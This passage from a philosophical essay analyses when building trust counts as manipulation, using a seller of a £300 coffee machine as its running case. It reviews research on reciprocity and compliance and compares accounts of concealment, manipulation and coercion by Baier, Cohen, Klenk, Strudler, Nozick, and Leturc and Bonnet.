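If the customer believed the seller, she will give a reason like "He said it was the best one, and he knows about these things." This can be an excellent reason, because most of what anybody knows about products comes from other people. Baier says that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The customer also needs some reason to think that the seller is competent. He has given her grounds for believing both if his advice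 has been accurate for years and he has sometimes advised her not to buy. Charm alone is not evidence of goodwill or competence, although it may feel like evidence to her.

If she wanted to please him, the reason will be closer to "He was so nice that I didn't want to disappoint him." That is a good reason to do someone a small kindness, but not to think that the product is worth the money. It also depends on her being right about the relationship, because people go out of their way for those who are fond of them. If his fondness was a sales method, she was being generous to someone who was only pretending to be fond of her.

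In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), sixty undergraduate women received requests from a person whom the experimenters had made likeable or unlikeable by varying how far the person seemed to share the student's attitudes and how favourably he or she appeared to have rated her. Agreement and praise are also obvious tools for anyone trying to be liked. Significantly more students complied with the liked person, but only when the request was relatively large. People probably grant small requests to almost anybody, so liking makes no difference. If so, a target who did something trivial for a charming person might well have done it for someone less likeable.

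If she felt that she owed him, she will say something like "After he'd spent an hour with me I could hardly leave with nothing." Gratitude can be a good reason to return a real favour. Baier objects to people who treat every gift as if it came with an IOU, and she prefers Hume's picture, in which one person spontaneously does a service and the other responds in kind. A seller who gives his time to put her in his debt expects something in return while letting her think the hour is a gift. Even if his help was sincere, an hour of it is a reason to thank him, and perhaps to come back when she needs something, but it is seldom a good reason to spend several hundred pounds.

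Psychologists also distinguish liking someone from owing them something. In Scientific American (2001), Robert Cialdini listed reciprocation and liking separately among six tendencies that lead people to comply with requests.

Dennis Regan's 1971 study is the best-known experiment on feeling indebted. According to the blog Behaviour Change (2015), a student took part alongside the experimenter's confederate, who posed as another participant. In one condition, the confederate gave the student a Coke as an unrequested favour. In another, the experimenter brought both of them a Coke, and in a third, nobody received anything. The confederate later asked the student to buy raffle tickets.

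| Who gave the student a Coke | Average number of tickets bought |
|---|---|
| The confederate | 1.73 |
| The experimenter | 1.08 |
| Nobody | 0.92 |

How many tickets students bought depended a good deal on whether the confederate or the experimenter gave them the Coke, so the good mood from a free drink can't fully explain the extra sales. But this comparison can't by itself show whether students felt indebted to the confederate or just liked him more, because we also tend to like people who bring us drinks. Regan had the students rate how much they liked the confederate, and according to The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity*, a page for marketers, he concluded that the favour worked because the recipient felt obliged to return it.

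The same page gives the ticket price as 25 cents, so the confederate's Coke raised average spending from about 23 cents to about 43. That is a large proportional effect, but such small sums are a weak basis for predicting how an hour of free advice affects the sale of a sofa.

### "You are free to refuse"

The seller's "you are free to check" resembles the compliance technique that Leturc and Bonnet mention. The evidence for that technique looks weaker the more closely one examines it.

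In Guéguen and Pascual's original experiment, confederates approached only 80 people. The technique's famous percentages represent four of 40 people who gave after the plain request and 19 of 40 who gave after hearing the phrase.

Many studies followed, and in 2013 the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter combined 42 of them. According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, they covered more than 22,000 people, and the phrase roughly doubled the chance that someone would say yes. In one later experiment, researchers asked visitors to a post office to hold a box containing a live spider larger than a man's hand. Irrational Labs, a behavioral science consultancy, reports that 58.3% agreed after hearing the phrase and 36.7% agreed without it.

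Irrational Labs also notes that two researchers in France had done most of this work, and that their papers contained errors suggesting carelessness, so a test by another team is more useful than another study from the same source. Farley, Kelly and colleagues ran two field experiments, *Free to Say No* (2017), asking people to fill in a survey or to lend a stranger their phone. Adding "feel free to say no" significantly increased compliance in both. By Irrational Labs' account, 45% agreed to each request without the phrase, and with it 76% agreed to fill in the survey and 95% to lend their phone.

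However, the most recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, found no reliable effect in the seven studies with a low risk of bias (g = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.40). Pascual, who helped run the original experiment, is one of its authors. The interval includes both a modest benefit and slight harm. The meta-analysis also estimated that 6% of studies like these should reach statistical significance, compared with about 5% by chance if the phrase had no effect. The published successes therefore probably give much too favourable a picture, and it is an open question whether the phrase works.

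The people in Guéguen and Pascual's experiment were dealing with strangers who had done nothing to earn their trust and had done them no favours. Even if the phrase influenced them, trust-building had little to do with it.

The seller's wording is also different, because he tells the customer that she is free to check his claims rather than free to refuse. If buyers do check, this is risky for a seller whose claims are false, so the offer is some evidence that they are true. If he has learned that hardly anyone checks, he risks little by offering, and a customer who reasons that he would not invite her to check unless he were honest has given up checking because he offered it. This would be a case of believing him, but experiments on the right to refuse provide very little evidence of how often it happens.

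### The ingratiator's dilemma

Building trust is harder than this suggests. Ingratiation means making yourself agreeable to someone in order to get something from them, and the social psychologist Edward E. Jones argued in 1964 that it contains a dilemma: the more a person needs someone else's favour, the more suspect their friendliness becomes. If a customer knows that a seller must make one more sale by Friday, she has a strong reason to discount the seller's charm, because the deadline gives the seller a strong motive to be charming.

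The dilemma gives the seller a reason to hide his need for the sale, since he can't easily stop needing it. He can be friendly for weeks before there is anything to buy, or talk the customer out of a cheap purchase so that she believes him about an expensive one. Inviting her to check his claims might also help, because desperate sellers don't usually encourage customers to read reviews.

How clearly the target could see the other person's aim also affects this check. A seller's compliments are a more likely explanation of why a customer bought if she had no idea he wanted anything. If she could see how badly he needed her money, the judge should look harder at the price and the product.

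This is only a tendency, and a sense of debt may still work where a compliment would not. Regan's confederate was open about his need. In The Copywriter Club's version of the request, he tells the student that he will get 50 dollars if he sells the most tickets and that he could use the money. Students who had accepted his Coke still bought more tickets. He did not say what the Coke was for, but someone who feels that she owes a favour may feel it just as strongly after learning that the other person needs the money.

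### Would she have done the same without the trust?

The check is whether the customer would have done the same thing if a seller she had no particular feelings about had offered her the same product at the same price, with the same information.

The replacement has to be a neutral stranger who gives her the same facts. If we imagine a seller she distrusts, almost every purchase will seem to depend on trust, because people avoid buying from those they think are cheating them. If the facts differ, we can't separate their effect from the effect of who told her.

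It also matters what counts as "the same thing." She might have bought a coffee machine from anyone, but chosen a cheaper one or waited for the sales. In that case, her trust explains why she bought this machine at this price, but not why she bought a coffee machine at all. If the seller wanted that result, her trust brought it about.

The case is harder if she bought on the seller's word but, without it, would have read the reviews, found them glowing and bought the same machine that same afternoon. Although she would have made the same purchase anyway, she actually acted on his word, so the judge should also ask what she relied on at the time. Here trust moved her but left her no worse off, and the judge should report both facts.

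The target's own account is useful but not decisive. Few of the students in Regan's experiment would have said they bought raffle tickets because the seller had given them a Coke, and a customer who now feels cheated may exaggerate the seller's influence over her. Her usual behavior is better evidence. If she always reads the refund terms when she buys from strangers but did not read this seller's, something about him probably led her to skip them.

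Experiments can't settle an individual case, but they can show how likely it is that a given influence mattered. In Guéguen and Pascual's study, 19 of the 40 people who heard the phrase gave money, and the other group's results suggest that about four of those 19 would have given anyway. Taken at face value, these figures mean the phrase moved about 15 people, but the data don't show which 15. If the true effect is as small as the seven best studies suggest, most of the people who gave would have given without hearing the phrase.

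Now suppose the concealing seller's product is a £300 coffee machine, and everything he tells the customer about it is true. It is very well made, nobody sells a better one, and the reviews he invites her to read confirm both claims. When she reads the same claims on a stranger's product page, she agrees that this is the best coffee machine she could buy, but she doesn't buy it because she drinks only two cups a week.

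With the seller, she never considers the two cups. He has been attentive for a month, and she now feels that he is looking out for her. When he recommends the machine, she assumes he has already considered whether it is right for her, though he never said so. Her beliefs about the machine are correct and the same in both versions, but she buys it only from him, because she relies on him to judge whether it is right for her, when she would have decided on her own that it wasn't.

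So she would not have done the same without the trust. The same might be true of the sincere seller's customer, who could also skip the question of the two cups because someone she trusted had recommended the machine. If the concealing seller's customer would have done the same without the trust, and had not acted on his word either, then his month of attention would have been wasted, and at most he would have tried to manipulate her through trust.

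## Finding what was concealed and whether it had to be

The customer who bought the £300 coffee machine knew that the man sold coffee machines, that sellers like to make sales, and that he had been friendly to her for a month. If she later complains that he hid something, he can fairly ask her what it was.

Anyone judging the case has to identify exactly what was concealed, because an influencer can hide several things, and in this case most of them were in plain view. They also have to ask whether the plan needed the secrecy. A seller may hide an aim that would not have bothered anyone, or one that would have led customers to refuse to buy.

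### Four things an influencer can hide

- **The act of influence.** The target doesn't know that anyone is influencing her. The subliminal advertiser in Leturc and Bonnet's paper is hiding this.
- **The mechanism.** She knows that someone wants to influence her, but not how it works. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a company that makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers can see the color, and they know the company wants to sell pills, but they don't realize that the color makes the pills seem stronger.
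- **The aim.** She doesn't know what result the influencer is after. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques believes in God, and he also believes that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, gives him the best arguments for atheism in the hope that he will kill himself, and Jacques does. James's arguments were all in the open, and only his purpose in giving them was not.
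- **The link between the friendliness and the aim.** She knows that he is friendly, and perhaps that he would like a sale, but not that he is friendly in order to get it.

The concealing seller hides only the aim and the link. His messages are obviously meant to affect what the customer thinks, and everybody knows that people buy more readily from those they trust. Even his aim is only partly hidden, because she knows that he would like to sell coffee machines, but not that he has spent a month working towards selling her this one.

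The link between the friendliness and the aim therefore matters most. A judge who asks "Did she know that he wanted to sell?" will hear "More or less" and may conclude that he hid nothing. It is better to ask what she thought the friendliness was for. Outside shops, the aim itself is more often a complete secret, as when a man befriends an elderly neighbour to get into her will.

Leturc and Bonnet's formula handles the aim better than the link between the friendly messages and that aim. It requires that the customer not know that the seller is deliberately getting her to buy. She can know that he hopes for a sale without knowing this. But suppose she thinks, "Of course he's getting me to buy it, that's what the discount is for," and takes the friendly messages to be something separate. She now knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy, so the formula is false of her case, even though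 she doesn't know what the messages were for. Leturc and Bonnet's prose description fits her case better, because they also describe the seller as hiding his strategy, which includes the friendliness.

### Covering up an aim and not mentioning it

People often don't mention what they want from us, and that alone doesn't make them manipulative. Cohen's example is a buyer who doesn't tell a vendor why he wants a product. The target being unaware of the influence isn't enough either. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of a nurse assisting at an operation, whose influence the patient may never notice, although the nurse isn't hiding anything.

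Leturc and Bonnet's definition excludes these cases because it requires the manipulator to make sure that the target doesn't know. Applied to the seller, this requirement separates several people who all leave the customer equally ignorant:

- One seller never explains his friendliness because the subject never comes up. He would tell her if she asked.
- Another waits three weeks before mentioning that he has a machine for sale, because he has worked out that an earlier mention would make her wary.
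- Another hears her ask whether he is this attentive to everyone who might buy something, and replies that he just likes talking about coffee.

The seller who waits and the one who gives the evasive reply both actively conceal the aim. The one who waits conceals it through timing, so he never has to say anything misleading.

Deliberate silence is harder to classify. A seller might notice that the customer has mistaken his sales technique for friendship, and say nothing because the mistake suits him. It helps to ask what he would do if the customer were about to find out. If a colleague started to mention the commission on coffee machines, the seller would let the colleague finish if he were merely reticent, but would change the subject if he were concealing it.

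Whether an unmentioned motive matters also depends on how the conversation came about. Cohen gives two versions of a story in which David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career because of who will be there. He doesn't mention that he wants to go out with a friend of hers and hopes the friend will come if Dina does. In the first version, Dina asks him whether she should go. Cohen says that David isn't manipulating her, because she wanted advice and he gave her good advice. In the second version, David approaches Dina, knowing that she is interested in him and is likely to read something into the invitation. Cohen considers this manipulation, although David says the same true things for the same reason.

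Whether the seller should have disclosed his wish for a sale also depends on the circumstances. His silence about it doesn't matter if the customer writes to ask which machine is best and he gives her a good answer. It matters much more if he writes first and can see that she takes his interest to be personal. There is no formula for judging which unmentioned motives matter. Cohen notes that if people always act partly out of self-interest, as many thinkers have believed, then counting every hidden interest would make almost all good advice manipulative.

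A seller may also hide an aim without knowing it. Suppose a company's training script tells staff to talk about the customer's life for a week before naming a product, and a new employee follows it because he thinks it is good manners. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who finds it strange to apologize for manipulating someone and add that one hadn't realized it. On most accounts, as on hers, manipulation has to be intentional, although Kate Manne has argued that some of it is unwitting. On Leturc and Bonnet's definition, the employee isn't a manipulator, because he doesn't intend the customer's ignorance, but whoever wrote the script may be.

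### Why concealment might belong to the concept

Like many writers before them, Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as partly a matter of concealment. They quote Robert Goodin, who argues from how people use the word. When we tell a man that someone is manipulating him, we think we are "telling him something he does not already know". There would be no point in telling him if targets could normally see the manipulation themselves.

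Later writers agree that something is hidden but disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several of their views. Alan Ware (1981) holds that the target doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her, so what is hidden is mainly the mechanism. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

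That last condition causes trouble in the coffee machine case. In one sense the customer could easily have become aware of the seller's aim, since a minute's suspicious thought would have revealed it. But she trusted him, and people aren't usually suspicious of someone they trust. If "easily" means easily for a suspicious person, the seller doesn't count as manipulating her, even though he concealed his aim, because his method is so familiar. It makes more sense to ask what was easy for her, given the trust he had built.

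Radim Belohrad (2019) places the secrecy in the manipulator's intention rather than in the influence. He writes, "The manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions." This fits the seller well, since the customer sees that he is being friendly but misjudges why. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that the manipulator use methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. The seller who says he just likes talking about coffee meets this condition, because he can deny his aim even if the customer half suspects it.

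Alan Strudler (2005) makes the most useful proposal for this case. He describes manipulation as getting someone to act differently through a series of steps that work only because she doesn't know about them. Because of the word "only", his description doesn't cover a seller who hides his strategy from a customer who would have bought just as happily if she had known it. Strudler offered this as a sufficient condition, so he allows for other kinds of manipulation.

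These views are appealing because many philosophers think that acting autonomously involves reflecting critically on what moves you, and you can't reflect on an influence you haven't noticed. A hidden aim has a similar effect, because a target who doesn't know what the other person wants may see no reason to be on guard.

Concealment also helps to distinguish manipulation from related forms of influence. Klenk, who rejects the covert influence view, explains the problem that view solves. If a target can see the whole influence and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she can see it and goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Neither case seems to leave room for manipulation. Adding concealment allows for a third case, in which a customer buys willingly but might not have done so if she had known more. Brännström and colleagues also keep concealment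 as a condition of manipulation in their formal work.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Much of what people call manipulation isn't hidden. A teenager who nags for a phone is open about what they want, and so are adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Klenk takes an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. She could have canceled even if she had known exactly what he was doing.

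Cohen adds cases where the influence is pleasant. Dan doesn't feel like doing a math problem, so he tells John that he finds it too hard and that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows he is vain about his ability and sees what Dan is doing, but solves the problem anyway.

Defenders of concealment have several replies, and they work to different degrees.

Belohrad's move from hidden influence to hidden intention doesn't help with the teenager, who hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it. Whitfield's appeal to deniability doesn't obviously help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether nagging and peer pressure depend on people being able to deny what they want, and the teenager is unlikely to try to deny it.

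Belohrad's better reply is that what matters is whether manipulators could be fully explicit about their intentions, not whether their targets sometimes see through them. If Janice's father had said, "I am now going to make you feel guilty so that you'll stay at home," he might well have spoiled the effect. Cohen answers that the guilt comes from the father's performance. Announcing that he could make her feel guilty, without doing it, would have no effect, but this doesn't show that the performance depends on secrecy.

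Cohen's other answer is that some influences survive full disclosure. In research on open-label placebos, doctors give patients pills with no active ingredient and tell them so, and there is growing evidence that the pills still help. This shows that an announced influence can work, but many people would say the doctor isn't manipulating a patient who knows what the pill is and why it is offered, and agrees to take it. John's math problem is a stronger example of manipulation, because Dan is still playing on a weakness after John has noticed.

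One could also reclassify every open case as coercion, as Belohrad does. Cohen replies that this would excuse far too much, since a husband could defend his adultery by saying he was openly seduced.

Klenk has a different objection, which also applies to the hidden cases. Suppose a car salesman tries to play on a buyer's pride by telling her to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in that car. If she sees through him, then on the covert influence view he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk finds this odd, because it makes the answer depend on how alert she was, when it ought to depend on what he did. Even luck could change the answer, since she might happen to overhear him explaining the trick to a trainee.

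This objection also applies to Leturc and Bonnet, although Klenk doesn't discuss them. In their logic, whatever an agent deliberately brings about is true. Concealment therefore has to succeed, because the seller has deliberately brought about the customer's ignorance only if the customer is in fact ignorant.

But this result is less strange than it sounds. A liar whom nobody believes has still tried to deceive, and the same goes for the car salesman who failed to manipulate the buyer. Klenk considers a version of the covert view that requires only attempted concealment, and he notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject it. Someone judging the case doesn't have to choose between these views. They can report what the salesman tried to hide and whether the buyer found out, though anyone assessing his character will care mostly about what he tried to hide.

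The replies don't show that all manipulation requires concealment, because nagging, guilt trips and open flattery are too common and too clearly manipulative to exclude. But these tactics work by making refusal unpleasant or agreement pleasant, and neither effect depends on what the target believes about the other person's motives. The teenager's parents, for example, can give in to nagging without thinking it is for their own good. Influence through trust does depend on what the target believes about the other person's motives.

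### Careless influence

Klenk's own proposal does not require concealment. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method will show her any reasons she may have to do so. A useful question is whether he would have used the same method if it had shown her no such reasons.

The concealing seller clearly would have. The customer learned nothing from his month of attention about whether someone who drinks two cups a day should spend £300 on a coffee machine, and he would have been just as attentive to a customer who drank only tea. The sincere seller invites the customer to check his claims so she can judge for herself whether to buy.

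The open seller tells the customer why he is being nice to her, but she still learns nothing about the machine from his niceness. If he doesn't care about that, Klenk would say that he is manipulating her too, whereas Leturc and Bonnet would say that he is only influencing her. Klenk accepts that his account will count a great many sales as manipulative, but he doesn't see this as a serious problem because he doesn't think that all manipulation is wrong.

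Carelessness explains the nagging teenager and Janice's father much better than concealment does. It works less well when someone gives excellent reasons but keeps his purpose to himself. When David approaches Dina about the party, he chooses true and relevant reasons, and Cohen adds that David is too honest to use any other kind. So he doesn't seem careless in Klenk's sense, yet the way he uses Dina still looks manipulative.

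The same could be true of a seller who befriends customers because he has found that they listen properly to the facts about a machine only when a friend explains them. If friendship didn't get the facts across, he would hand out a leaflet. He cares whether his method shows them their reasons, so he isn't manipulative on Klenk's account. But his customers think he befriended them because he liked them, and many would be hurt to learn otherwise. An account of manipulation that doesn't cover this leaves out what they would complain about.

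### One feature among ten

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, suggests no longer looking for a single essential feature. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that each of a set of features counts towards it, none is necessary, and cases with more of them are more typical. Non-transparency is one of the ten features he lists. Others include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, acting for the influencer's own sake, and making the target a pawn in the influencer's larger plan.

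The concealing seller has most of these features. He hides his aim, acts for his own benefit and gives the customer a part in a plan she doesn't know about. If she is lonely and he has noticed, he is also exploiting a vulnerability.

One of Cohen's less obvious features is a low baseline expectation of influence. People expect sellers to try to influence them, so a seller's charm is less surprising than the same charm from a neighbour who turns out to be after an inheritance. The neighbour took advantage of a setting in which nobody was on guard, which helps to explain why his concealment seems so much worse than a simple count of what each man hid would suggest.

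The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of these features also come in degrees. The open seller is fully transparent. A second seller doesn't mention his aim but would admit it if asked, a third times his messages to keep the question from coming up, and a fourth denies the aim when the customer asks. On Cohen's view, a judge can say that the fourth is more clearly a manipulator than the second without finding the exact point where manipulation begins.

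The lack of a boundary doesn't prevent the study of manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one. A judge who has to give a yes or no answer will find the view harder to apply, since it doesn't specify how many features are enough.

The main views sort three of the cases as follows.

| View | Concealing seller | Open seller | Nagging teenager |
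|---|---|---|---|
| Leturc and Bonnet: deliberate use of the target, with concealment | Manipulates | Does not | Does not |
| Belohrad: a false show of intention | Manipulates | Does not | Does not |
| Klenk: carelessness about showing reasons | Manipulates | Manipulates, if he doesn't care whether his charm shows her a reason to buy | Manipulates, on the same condition |
| Cohen: a cluster of features | Close to a typical case | Further from one | Has some of the features |

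All four count the concealing seller as a manipulator, so the dispute about whether manipulation is always hidden mainly affects the verdict on the open seller.

### Why trust-building needs the secret

Even if manipulation in general can be open, there is a good argument that manipulation through trust can't be, at least when the trust is of the kind that Baier described. For the coffee machine, it goes like this:

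1. The customer bought the machine because she trusted the seller to judge whether it was right for her.
2. She trusted him with that judgement because she believed that he was attentive out of concern for her.
3. In fact, he was attentive in order to sell her the machine.
4. If she had known this, she would not have believed that he was attentive out of concern for her.
5. So she would not have trusted him with the judgement, and would not have bought the machine.

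If this is right, the sale depended on her ignorance, as Strudler's description requires. Had she known the aim, she would have lost the belief that supported her trust. The nagging teenager's plan doesn't rely on such a belief, so knowledge of the aim wouldn't undermine it in this way.

Step 4 is the questionable one, because people can have more than one motive. Baier's shopkeeper wants profits and also wishes his customers no harm, and they trust him knowing both. Learning that someone wants something from you doesn't by itself show that he doesn't care about you. A doctor may work hard to gain a patient's trust so that the patient will take an unpleasant medicine. If she tells him so, he will probably trust her just as much, because her aim is to make him better, as he assumed all along.

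Trust collapses when the aim contradicts what the truster believed about the motive. The customer believed the seller would tell her if the machine was wrong for her. His aim gave him a reason not to, and he acted on it. If he had wanted the sale but been willing to lose it rather than sell her something she didn't need, step 4 would have failed, and she could have learned everything about him without losing her trust.

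Baier proposed a similar test in *Trust and Antitrust*, asking whether a relationship of trust could survive if each person knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. By this test, the relationship is bad to the extent that either person relies on something in the other that this knowledge would weaken. Her signs that something has gone wrong include concealment by the trusted person and threats by the person who trusts.

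The concealing seller's relationship with his customer fails this test. He relies on her belief that he is looking out for her, and she would stop believing it if she learned he was counting on it to make a sale. The sincere seller relies on his advice being good and on her being able to check it, and she could trust him more for knowing this.

Baier's test is about whether a relationship is morally sound, and it covers everything both people rely on. The disclosure test, a narrower and purely factual version, is more convenient for judging a single act of influence. The test is whether the target would have kept her trust, and still done what she did because of it, if she had learned the influencer's aim.

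The test is easy to apply unfairly. If we imagine the customer finding the seller's private notes after a month of friendship, she will be furious, but partly because he hid something from her all that time. Almost any secret looks bad when discovered this way. To find out whether the aim itself would have put her off, we have to imagine that he told her at the beginning, in an ordinary tone of voice, and then behaved exactly as he did.

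The test also has to be applied to the right secret. Cohen describes Michael, who gives Rachel excellent advice to take a master's degree. He plans to take one himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans by keeping a straight face and speaking without enthusiasm. Rachel would reject the advice if she learned about them. Cohen says that Michael is acting manipulatively, but Michael has no ulterior motive. If Rachel learned only that he wanted her to do well, she would have no reason to trust him less. The secret protects her from her own contrariness rather than sustaining a false belief about his goodwill.

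A failed test isn't proof of a selfish aim either. In another of Cohen's examples, Nicole's neighbour Isaac has had a stroke and feels worthless. She is about to buy a shelf from a shop when she remembers that he is proud of his carpentry, so she asks him to help instead. He thinks she has come because she needs him, and he is delighted. If she had told him she was asking to cheer him up, it probably wouldn't have worked. Her purpose was kind, but her plan depended on secrecy as much as the concealing seller's did.

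### Would the charm work anyway?

The natural comparison for the disclosure test is the open seller, who behaves just like the concealing one but tells the customer why. If she would have bought the machine from him too, the secrecy made no difference.

His charm may well work, since compliments are pleasant even when we know what they are for. John solves the math problem although he can see that Dan is flattering him. Cohen's best-known kind of example is drug companies sending attractive and attentive representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. The doctors know what the representatives want, but according to Cohen the attention still works, because the companies would otherwise stop paying for it.

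That is fairly weak evidence. Representatives also bring information about drugs, which may account for some of the prescriptions, and companies can waste money for a long time. A doctor may also know that a representative wants to influence her but be sure that she is immune. In that case the aim is open, but part of the mechanism, its effect on her own decisions, is still hidden from her.

Even if we accept the example, it doesn't show that trust survives disclosure. The doctors enjoy the attention, but they need not believe that the representative cares about them or their patients, just as John need not believe that Dan admires him. The earlier distinction between believing someone, liking him and feeling indebted to him matters here because disclosure affects each differently.

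People can still like an amusing man after he admits that he wants a sale. They can also still feel indebted, as Regan's raffle-ticket experiment suggests. But Regan's confederate disclosed only that he wanted to sell the tickets, not that the Coke was linked to the request. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether people would repay a favour if they had been told it was a sales technique.

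Open-label placebos are even less like the seller's case. The patient's symptoms improve, but nobody has used a show of goodwill to get him to do something. If anything, the treatment depends on him trusting a doctor who has been honest with him.

A direct test of the argument would have to give two groups of customers the same friendly attention, tell one group at the start that the attention was meant to produce a sale, and measure both trust and purchases. Measuring purchases alone would not be enough, because informed customers who bought just as much might still trust the seller, or might have stopped trusting him and bought because they liked him.

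We can roughly predict what the open seller's customer would do about the coffee machine. She has no reason to think he has considered whether two cups a day justify the price, because he has told her that his attention has another purpose. So she has to consider it herself, and she already decided it wasn't worth it when she read about the same machine on a stranger's page. She might like him enough to buy it anyway, but she would know she was buying it as a favour to him or as a treat.

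His openness could also make her trust his honesty more. A man who admits that he is being nice to make a sale seems unlikely to lie about the water tank. She might reasonably take his word on the machine's quality but no longer let him decide whether she needs it. Someone who asks only whether disclosure would "destroy her trust" will miss that she can trust his honesty more while no longer trusting his concern for her.

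So the concealing seller had to hide his aim because of what his customer had trusted him to do. If she had trusted him only to describe the machine accurately, and had wanted it on that description, he could have announced his aim on the first day and still made the sale, so hiding it would have been unnecessary. Leturc and Bonnet would still call him a manipulator, because under their definition it matters whether he made sure she didn't know, not whether he had to. Strudler's description would not cover this case, because the customer's ignorance didn't cause the purchase, but he leaves open whether it might be manipulation on other grounds.

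## Ruling out coercion, persuasion and plain deception

Suppose the customer had left her old coffee machine with the seller for repair, and he refused to return it until she bought the £300 one. She might have bought it without trusting him at all, and it would be a mistake to attribute the sale to his charm. It would also be a mistake if all he did was lie about the size of the water tank. The first case depends on a threat and the second on a false statement. A hidden aim is different from both, but it can occur alongside either, and those mixed cases are the hard ones to judge.

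### Threats and baselines

Most recent philosophy of coercion goes back to an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls this line of thought the "pressure" approach. In this approach, the coercer conveys, openly or by implication, that something bad will happen unless the target does what he demands. The target believes him and minds enough to act on it. The threat makes her choices worse by attaching a penalty to refusal.

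"Worse" needs a point of comparison, which philosophers call a baseline. Nozick's baseline, as quoted in *Coercive Wage Offers*, was the "normal and expected course of events". The robber's victim would normally have kept both his wallet and his life, so the robber is threatening him. A shop that gives a discount to anyone who buys two machines is making an offer, because customers don't normally get the discount.

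Nozick saw that what normally happens may itself be wrong. Suppose an owner beats his slave every day and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) also builds morality into the baseline, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thinks that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

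The seller who holds the old machine hostage makes a threat on either baseline. Anderson lists a similar standard example, a dry cleaner who won't return a customer's laundry unless she pays an unjust extra $10. "Buy today, because the price goes up by £50 tomorrow" is different. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. So a customer who felt hurried by the deadline hasn't shown that the seller coerced her. If the price wasn't going up, he lied to her, which is a separate complaint.

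### Why a threat has to be seen

A robber who points his gun at a man absorbed in his phone won't get the wallet until the man looks up. The threat gives the man a reason to hand over his wallet, but he can't act on that reason unless he knows about the threat and what the robber wants. Nozick therefore counted an act as coercion only if the target knows about the threat.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claimed that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In the coffee machine example, the customer could still buy the machine for £300 or keep her money after a month of friendly messages, but the messages had changed how she chose between the two.

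Raz's claim doesn't fit every case neatly. The host who hides his drunk guest's car keys removes an option, and on Leturc and Bonnet's definition he is a manipulator. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a psychology class that conditioned its behaviorist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. He could still lecture from the corner, but not with an approving class in front of him. Greenspan says that the students limited his options by how they packaged them together. A month of friendliness can also limit the customer's options, because he may no longer be able to turn down the machine without feeling unkind. Raz's claim still helps to find where most of the change took place.

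One way to distinguish coercion from strategic trust-building is to ask what would happen if the target noticed less or more. A robbery fails if the victim doesn't notice the threat, because a coercer needs the target to see the pressure. A strategic trust-builder needs the target not to see his aim, so the concealing seller loses the sale if his customer notices it, at least where she was relying on his concern for her.

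The first half of that contrast holds only for coercion by threat. Anderson prefers the older "enforcement" approach, which defines coercion as using superior power to constrain what someone can do. Handcuffing a man is a clear case, and handcuffs work whether or not he understands why he is wearing them. But physical force seldom looks like trust-building, so such cases are unlikely to confuse anybody.

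### The 2020 formula for coercion

Leturc and Bonnet define coercion in words as influence by open pressure. Applied to the sale, their formula is

E^d_i(E^d_j q ∧ K_j E^d_i E^d_j q ∧ ψ), for at least one ψ in Σ

or in words, the seller deliberately brings it about that the customer deliberately buys and knows that he is deliberately getting her to. The flaw in their manipulation formula doesn't recur here. Nobody can know something false, so if she knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy, then he is. But the formula has no pressure in it.

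The result appears at u, the world where the customer buys without trusting the seller on quality and knows that he intended the sale. She deliberately buys in w, u and v, but u is the only world where she knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy. The overlap is {u}, which is on the seller's list at u, so Leturc and Bonnet conclude that he coerced her. Yet nothing in their description of u suggests that he threatened her, and almost every customer knows that the shop wants to sell her something.

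The conclusion also seems to conflict with their remark that ordinary, unhidden advertising is "only influence". The two claims are compatible if the advertiser doesn't care whether viewers realize what he is doing, because the formula counts influence as coercion only if he makes them realize it on purpose. But many advertisers label their advertisements as such. The open seller also makes sure that the customer knows his aim, so under the formula he coerces her by being honest about it, and he could avoid coercing her by keeping it to himself.

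A repaired formula has to include the threat. Let T stand for "if she doesn't buy, he will make her worse off than the baseline". The conditions would then be

E^d_i E^d_j q, and also E^d_i B_j T

so that the seller deliberately gets her to buy and deliberately makes her believe the threat. Belief is enough, because a robber with a toy gun still coerces.

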